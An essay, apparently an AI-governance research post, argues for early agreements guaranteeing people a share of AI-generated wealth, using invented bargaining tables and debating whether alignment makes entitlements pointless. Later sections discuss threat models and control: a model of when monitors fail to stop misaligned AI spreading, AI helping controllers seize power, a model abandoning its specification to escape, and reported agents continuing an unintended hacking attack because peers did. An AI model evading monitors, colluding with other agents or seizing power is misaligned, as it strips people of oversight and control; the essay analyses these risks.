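Waiting reduces the expected gain even if nobody knows which way the odds will move. Suppose the American chance is 80% today and is equally likely to be 65% or 95% next year. A deal today would secure 84% of the total gain. A deal next year would secure 96% if the chance had fallen to 65%, or 37% if it had risen to 95%, an average of about 66%. Forethought finds that the trailing country has more reason to hurry. The leader might do better by holding out, but its rival can offer it a larger share of the gain for signing now.

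This depends on how much the two governments value extra resources. If they valued every unit equally, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split, so they would refuse the split. A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and comfortable probably fits Forethought's assumption, but one that wants to shape the whole future may not. Overconfidence is a smaller problem. Even if each government believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would want at least 3,981 units, and there would be enough for both.

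The example is much less encouraging for the citizen who was promised a yearly payment in 2026. She has almost no chance of controlling a leading AI company, so her position is like China's in the last row, and a hard bargainer could offer her little more than 1 unit. Her reason to act early is that her leverage is falling. But she could also benefit from acting while engineers, managers and investors don't yet know whether they will need support themselves. They might vote in 2027 for a generous guarantee that they would reject in 2040.

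### Rules for wealth that nobody owns yet

States could also agree in advance how to divide new resources. The largest are in space, since the Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill fears that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to reach the resources keeps them indefinitely. He thinks sharing should appeal even to a likely winner, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. In the example above, the guaranteed share would be worth 8,000 units and the gamble about 1,585.

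Space law has mostly postponed deciding who is entitled to resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there but leaves it unclear what companies may take. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and its members promise that when mining is about to become feasible, they will write rules for sharing those resources. By then, countries will know which of them can mine. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

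Newer proposals have the same weakness. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024), a summary of expert opinions, lists a process like the Moon Agreement's among the options. O'Brien's proposal, on the UN space office's website, would give companies property rights in return for public obligations but postpone sharing money because governments can't agree on it now. Companies would then have the property rights, which they want most, before anyone had secured a payment for them.

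A better rule might fix the payment now but delay its start. MacAskill suggests restrictions that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A sharing rule could use the same threshold. As with the windfall clause, signatories would expect to give up little if they agreed while the windfall seemed remote.

The United States may already have better odds than its rivals of dominating space. In a podcast released by Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could still jam or hack satellites and attack launch sites, so a 99% share of launch capacity would not mean a 99% chance of dominating space. But such a lead gives the United States less reason to share. A deal with China might still suit both countries if it also covered industry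 on Earth, where China could pull ahead.

Diplomats have so far discussed much smaller questions. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The talks achieved little. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that prospects have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

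### What might people get wrong?

The simplest reason to wait is that people might lock in the wrong entitlements. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that past generations were confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, but their descendants found many of those societies appalling. Our ideas about who deserves what may look just as bad in a century.

People also don't know what form AI wealth will take. A 1900 law giving every citizen a share of the nation's land, mines and railways would have left out the radio spectrum. Forethought notes that people treated the first serious proposal to auction the spectrum as a joke, yet American auctions have since raised tens of billions of dollars. Even a well-chosen amount can become too small as the economy grows. A guaranteed $20,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, is a little over a fifth of American output per person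 today. If output per person grew tenfold, it would be about 2%.

Governments can usually correct such errors because rulers die, voters change their minds, and rebels or invaders overthrow regimes that refuse to change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could remove these sources of change. A government could train an AI to understand a constitution, including what its drafters would have thought about cases they never considered. It could store exact copies of the AI in many places, with error correction to keep them from degrading. If a working copy's goals seemed to drift, officials could start up the original and ask it to judge. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. AI police and soldiers loyal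 to the constitution would prevent a revolt.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude in *AGI and Lock-in* that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim that it is likely, and it requires engineers to solve alignment first. They are also more confident that AI could preserve information than that an AI's goals would never change as it learned. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his earlier argument that this could be the most important century in history, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing analysis, but nobody can test its predictions about millions of years.

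MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, use them to secure twenty more, and use those to secure another forty. A badly designed entitlement that lasted that long would cover most of a person's adult life. The danger doesn't depend on those exact time spans.

The same methods could preserve a good promise, including the promise to the citizen. But choosing bad terms does more harm as people get better at making promises permanent.

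### Comparing the two mistakes

In this invented comparison, a deal's quality is the benefit it gives people divided by the benefit they would have got from the same share if its terms had been chosen with hindsight. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| What people do | Share they can get | Chance the other side keeps the deal | Quality of the terms | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
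| Agree now | 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.0% |
| Agree now, on badly mistaken terms | 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Agree now, with little means of enforcement | 20% | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.8% |
| Wait, and lose most leverage | 3% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4% |
| Wait, and keep most leverage | 15% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12.2% |

The late deals are more reliable because people either ask for little more than the stronger side would give anyway or can still punish a breach. The early deals depend heavily on enforcement. On these numbers, if the other side is more than about 20% likely to keep an early deal, agreeing now is still better than waiting and losing most leverage.

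The table undervalues agreeing now because it treats the choice as final, when people whose early deal fails can try again. If the other side breaks the deal in the first row, people will get a late deal half of the time. Including those late deals raises the value of agreeing now from 6.0% to 7.2% if leverage collapses and to 12.1% if it doesn't. Agreeing now is then much better than waiting if leverage collapses and almost as good if it doesn't.

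This result could fail in two ways. People might give up their leverage to get the early deal, for example by promising never to halt deployment. Or the early deal might hold, but on terms so poor that people would have done better without it. With the mistaken terms in the second row, agreeing early would be worth only 8.1% if people kept their leverage, compared with 12.2% for waiting. Both are reasons to make the early agreement a minimum rather than a full settlement.

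### A floor, with the rest left open

People could set a guaranteed minimum that is enough for everyone to live on, fix it as a percentage of national output so that it grows with the economy, and bargain for more later. If they set the minimum too low in 2027, they would lose only the part of the shortfall that they couldn't win later. The guarantee would also need to include a say in later decisions.

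MacAskill would leave other questions open, above all what rights AI systems should have and how people should use space, because nobody yet knows enough to answer them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. The citizen would want her floor protected this way, so that voters could improve it but no minister or company could remove it.

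MacAskill also recommends that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after the world's computers have done a certain amount of work. Using computer work as the measure would make laws expire sooner if AI progress sped up. Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years." Madison replied that property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and that supporters of the old arrangements would fight bitterly with those who wanted new ones.

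Madison's objection is a strong argument against putting an expiry date on the citizen's payment. If the payment lapsed in 2047, the citizen would have to win it again with whatever leverage she had left. Expiry dates are better suited to the things people grant, such as operating licences or exclusive rights to a resource. Those would lapse while the payment continued.

Temporary terms can also persuade cautious parties to join. Intelsat, an international satellite network led by the United States, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started in 1969, and those agreements took effect in 1973. According to MacAskill, other countries joined partly because the first terms were temporary. They also did better in the second negotiation, which capped any member's votes at 40%, when the American member had begun with about 61%. But those countries were becoming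 more important to the network, while people bargaining over AI expect to become less important.

Individuals need protection from signing away their shares too early, even if the national deal is sound. Forethought's 10% limit on what a person may commit would have to be a lifetime limit, based on her original claim. If she could sell a tenth of what remained every year, she would have only 35% left after ten years. Forethought also suggests letting people trade only if they can show that they understand the deal, but a test strict enough to help would exclude many people.

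Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or on outrageously unfair terms, but bad judgment alone is not enough. Forethought would let courts undo deals over future AI wealth on wider grounds, provided that judges could tell a mistake from bad luck. For example, someone who sold a lifetime of AI income for a month's rent, without understanding what it might be worth, probably has grounds for complaint, while someone who insured a house that never burned down does not.

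### Every review is a new negotiation

A review date lets people correct mistakes, but it also lets a party that has grown stronger demand more. Suppose the United States and China split everything evenly for twenty years and then renegotiated when the American chance of winning a contest had risen to 99%. The United States would then accept no less than a 91% share. Forethought adds that if both sides knew a review was coming, they might race to be ahead by then, and the original deal might collapse early.

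The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty didn't know what Antarctica's resources were worth. The treaty let any country with full voting rights call a review conference thirty years after it came into force, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. All the voting countries had to ratify any change, which protected the weaker ones. But if a change agreed at the conference hadn't taken effect within two years, any member could give notice and leave two years later. A strong country therefore couldn't impose new terms, but it could threaten to leave.

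The clause became usable in 1991, and no country has used it. The members had tried to settle the question of mining in 1988 with the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, whose preamble noted only that exploitable minerals "may exist". Australia and France refused to support it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining altogether. From 2048 any voting country can call for a review of the ban.

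So a bargain made in ignorance has lasted for more than sixty years. This is only mildly encouraging, because mining in Antarctica has never been profitable and no country has had much to gain by breaking the rules. A review of AI entitlements would come when there was far more wealth to take.

Negotiators could limit the damage by keeping the old terms in force until both sides accept new ones, and by letting a review raise the floor but lower it only if the people who depend on it approve in a separate vote. A controller strong enough to ignore the agreement could ignore these rules too, so the date of the review matters as much as its rules. For example, a review that begins when human labour falls below a chosen share of what AI systems need would take place while people could still withhold labour that those systems need.

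### Who is missing from the table?

Forethought's general case for early deals is that everyone who signs expects to benefit and nobody else is hurt. Its own example makes it doubtful that nobody else is hurt, because two countries divide all 10,000 units between them and nearly four fifths of the world's people live in neither country.

Suppose the United States and China kept 45% each and left 10% for everyone else. Under logarithmic utility, each would lose little by keeping 4,500 units instead of 5,000, and each American's share would still be more than 80 times that of a person in the remaining countries. But poorer countries have little leverage to demand such a concession. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have some because they supply chips or the machines that make them. India and many poorer countries are more concerned with who gets access to the most advanced models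 and on what conditions, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). Their best opportunity may be to join a shared project. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, an international effort would be more likely than a purely American one to produce a formal agreement on sharing the benefits.

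People who aren't born yet can't bargain. If a government gave out a fixed number of shares to everyone alive in 2027, a child born in 2030 would have only what her parents saved for her. A fund that paid every living person would include her, but each payment would shrink if the population grew faster than the fund.

But paying each person requires defining who counts as a person. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because software can copy itself far faster than people can have children. If ten billion humans shared equally with a trillion AI systems, humans would get about 1%. If the rule excluded AI systems forever and some of them turned out to have feelings and interests, it would unfairly deny a share to most of the beings who would ever live. It would also give capable systems a reason to break the agreement. MacAskill warns, however, that granting AI systems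 too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control of AI.

An early agreement could leave some entitlements open by setting aside part of the wealth, perhaps a fifth, for people not yet born and for AI systems if they prove to have a claim. Until these claimants could defend the money themselves, its trustees would have to protect it from the governments and companies that had agreed to set it aside.

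## Is securing entitlements unnecessary if alignment succeeds and useless if it fails?

Some people who expect extremely powerful AI would regard most of this bargaining as a waste of time. They think the future depends on whether engineers can align AI with people before it becomes stronger than people are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI that is powerful enough to run the economy will either be aligned with people or not.
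2. If it is, it will provide for them whether or not anyone has promised them a share.
3. If it isn't, it will be able to ignore any promise.
4. So a promised share makes no difference in either case.
5. People should therefore put their effort into alignment alone.

Step 4 follows from the first three. Step 5 needs a further assumption, that working on entitlements does nothing to make alignment more likely.

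### Who argues each half

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this outlook "all or nothing" and say it is common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other problem will matter, but if it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view.

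The online essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that securing entitlements is unnecessary if alignment succeeds and useless if it fails, in response to investors who expect their AI shares to buy them whole galaxies. In its view, an AI that really cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. A misaligned AI would have no more reason to respect property than the Spanish had to leave the Aztecs their gold. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only while somebody powerful backs them.

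Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, likens legal claims on a superintelligence to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Dos Capital*. He thinks how wealth is divided among humans is the wrong thing to worry about when nobody has explained why humans would still own or control any of it.

### How much would an independent AI have to care?

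Mohseni supports the second half with a calculation. Proposition 3 of the model covers an AI that needs nobody and that nobody can hurt, so people have no leverage over it. Whatever it leaves to people is a loss to its own goal. It will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if it gives their welfare enough weight. That weight, α, runs from 0 (it cares only about its own goal) to 1 (it cares only about people), and it must be at least:

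α = κx ÷ (κx + b)

κ is the AI's capability, measured by how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. The share of resources people need to live as well as before is x, and b is the welfare they get from it, which is about 0.63 in Mohseni's formula.

Suppose again that resources are ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of them. If κ is 10, leaving them that tenth sets back the AI's own goal by 1 unit and gives people 0.63 units of welfare. The AI will do it only if 0.63α is more than 1 − α, so α must be above 0.61. The last column of the table gives the weight people would need if the AI could also dictate terms.

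| AI capability (κ) | Lowest possible α | α needed if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The individual numbers depend on the units. If Mohseni had measured the AI's output in units ten times as large, a capability of 10 would have become 1, and the same AI would have needed a weight of only 0.14. The upward trend appears in any units, but it depends on the assumption that no amount of resources can satisfy the AI's goals. Otherwise, the required weight would level off.

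It would also level off if resources became more productive in human hands as fast as the AI became more capable. The last column would then stay at 0.73. Mohseni agrees that the assumption of insatiable goals could be false, but points out that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point.

Mohseni concludes that institutions meant to bind an AI that doesn't care about people only move the question of alignment to the enforcer. People without leverage would depend on the goodwill of any AI that enforced the law, and a constraint built into the uncaring AI itself would be a form of alignment.

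This is correct, but alignment may be easier to achieve for an enforcer. The enforcer only has to carry out a rule, such as paying each citizen a fixed percentage, and engineers may find that easier to build and test than a near-total concern for human welfare. Somebody also has to write the rule first, which people do when they fix an entitlement.

### Aligned with whom?

The second premise assumes that an aligned AI would be aligned with people in general. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which means that a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on everyone else. Better engineering can solve direct alignment problems, but social alignment problems usually come from conflicts between what individuals want and what is good for the group, so they call for rules on developers, operators and the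 AI systems themselves. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

Direct alignment alone could be very bad for the citizen who was promised a yearly payment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AI would pursue bad ends if the people directing it did, and that they could use it to take control of humanity. This danger may come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an AI could seize power more easily by helping people who already have a lot of it than by acting alone. Nobody could then ask a later, wiser AI to restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control that AI too.

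Concentrated power does not always end this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can concentrate power while working as its operators intend. But it says anyone predicting permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. The histories of treaties and votes provide some of those explanations.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argues that companies train AI to follow a written specification, and have no reason to start building one so devoted to the moral good that it would redistribute all wealth. The specification will probably continue to require AI to serve users, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. In that case, money and property could survive into the new economy, partly because rich and influential people would want them to.

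Other commenters found this too trusting. The writer of the reply thought a chief executive would need help from too many colleagues to secretly redirect the AI to personal ends. One commenter then asked whether it would be equally hard for a whole company to favour itself over the rest of the world.

If the reply is right, the citizen's income in 2046 depends on the law and on who can change it. Her dispute is with other people, as it would be without AI, and an entitlement could make a large difference. Mowshowitz accepts that if people kept control of such a rich economy, a very small tax could keep everybody in great comfort. He adds that once the recipients have no leverage, the payment is charity. An early agreement would have to keep the payment from becoming charity.

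### Following rules without caring about people

Alignment also comes in degrees. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* predicts that AI systems with human-level abilities will be partly misaligned. Such a system might respect rules while caring little about anyone's welfare. A bank's computer already works this way, paying customers what is in their accounts regardless of how much they need.

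Entitlements would matter more than anything else to people who depended on an AI like this. Like a law-following AI, it would pay the citizen only what she was legally owed, and if she was owed nothing, paying her nothing would not be a malfunction. So the second premise fails here even though the AI is safe and obedient.

An almost perfectly aligned AI would still make mistakes. As Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, even a very low failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. If a payments system served eight billion people and wrongly refused one in a million, it would refuse 8,000 people each time it paid out. If the payments were a legal entitlement rather than a favour, those people could demand a correction instead of only asking for one.

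### Could AI systems keep each other in line?

The third premise treats misaligned AI as a single power. Assadi argues that if there are many AI systems, each might protect human property for fear of being robbed next. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counters that AI systems could have laws among themselves that leave humans out, just as people have property law but never extended it to dodos.

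Some early evidence suggests that AI systems can excuse one another's misconduct as well as check it. In an experiment Großmann describes, groups of agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. In a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents recognised that the attack was not what people had intended and carried on. One gave "peers doing it" as a reason. Nobody had shown that the agents in either case were well aligned to begin with, so both cases are weak evidence about groups of aligned systems.

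Under Mohseni's Proposition 7, monitoring would work if misaligned AI systems lost more to penalties, on average, than aligned systems give up. Suppose AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people, and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned system half of the time and take half of its resources, its expected loss is 25%. That is more than the 20% aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems die out. If monitors catch it only 30% of the time, its expected loss is 15%, and misaligned systems spread.

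If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With the better monitoring in this example, misaligned systems would take over once they made up more than a fifth of the total. A more generous human share would also need stricter monitoring. If aligned systems left people 30% of their resources, an expected loss of 25% would no longer deter misaligned ones. Anyone negotiating a share that AI systems will have to pay should therefore negotiate the monitoring at the same time.

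### Entitlements as instructions

Entitlements may also influence what developers build. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that somebody has to decide what AI should be aligned with. For example, if an AI is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, its developers need to decide in advance what it should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a benefit in AI systems that refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones.

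If a constitution guaranteed the citizen's payment, training AI to uphold the constitution would also train it to protect the payment. Without the guarantee, the same training would give her no such protection. An entitlement could also make alignment more likely if, like a windfall clause, it gave companies racing to develop AI less reason to neglect safety. For both reasons, step 5 is doubtful even if step 4 is true.

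However, a written guarantee does not make an AI honour it. A comment under *On Owning Galaxies* notes that a model could understand its specification thoroughly and follow it in new situations, yet abandon it when it had a real opportunity to escape or take over. Entitlements can give alignment researchers a clearer goal, but they don't help researchers achieve it.

### Would the middle cases last?

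Defenders of the dilemma can accept that these middle cases are possible and still expect them to end badly. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers "no" but says that partial alignment would still probably be catastrophic. It argues that an AI could behave well 95% of the time without producing a good outcome, and that researchers can safely study only weak systems, which will differ in many important ways from the first system strong enough to take over.

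Mowshowitz also expects that any world in which AI runs the economy and humans own it would be short-lived. On this view, the middle cases are a brief stage before one of the two extremes.

Even if the middle period were short by historical standards, it could take up a large part of someone's life. If it lasted from 2040 to 2060, the citizen would live through it from her mid-forties to her mid-sixties. What people did during those years might also determine which extreme followed. But nobody can say with confidence how long the period would last, and if it lasted only months, an entitlement would be worth very little to her.

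A guarantee might also make people feel safer than they are. Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that most economic models of a world with AGI assume its basic structure will resemble today's, and that these models can leave people more confused than if they had admitted the subject is hard. Voters who had won a constitutional payment might similarly assume that the constitution would still matter, and stop demanding safety tests. Großmann fears the opposite kind of complacency, that people will put off measures they already need while they wait for a solution to alignment that may never come.

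### An example with four scenarios

Suppose people are choosing between a campaign for entitlements and a programme of alignment research. A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* advises planning for futures that might last a long time and that people can influence, and mostly ignoring futures in which everyone soon dies, unless those make up most of the probability. The table below applies this advice using invented numbers. Scores from 0 to 100 show how well off most people are, and the last column multiplies each scenario's probability by the points an entitlement adds.

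| What AI is like | Probability | Score without an entitlement | Score with one | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with everyone | 20% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Aligned only with its controllers | 30% | 20 | 50 | 9 |
| Follows rules without caring about people | 20% | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| Misaligned and able to ignore everyone | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An entitlement changes nothing in the first and last rows, as the dilemma claims. The whole expected gain of 15 points comes from the two middle rows.

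Suppose the campaign would raise the chance of securing an entitlement by 20 percentage points. It would then be worth a fifth of 15 points, or 3 points. If the same effort spent on alignment would move 2 percentage points of probability from the last row to the first, the alignment work would be worth 2 points, so the campaign would be the better choice.

The campaign is better than alignment research only if the middle rows have a combined probability of more than a third. Someone who gives the last row 90% and the middle rows 5% should value the campaign at only 0.3 points and work on alignment instead. An optimist who gives the first row 90% and the middle rows 5% should do the same, provided research could still move those 2 percentage points.

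The choice also reverses if the middle cases are so brief or unstable that an entitlement adds fewer than 20 points in them, rather than the 30 assumed in the table. False security could do more damage, because an entitlement would do no good overall if winning it made people so careless that 15 percentage points of probability moved from the first row to the last.

The comparison also assumes that alignment research would produce AI aligned with everyone. If the research only taught AI to obey its owners, it would move those 2 percentage points from the last row to the second. Most people would then gain 0.4 points from it without an entitlement and 1 point with one, so an entitlement would make the research 2.5 times as valuable to them.
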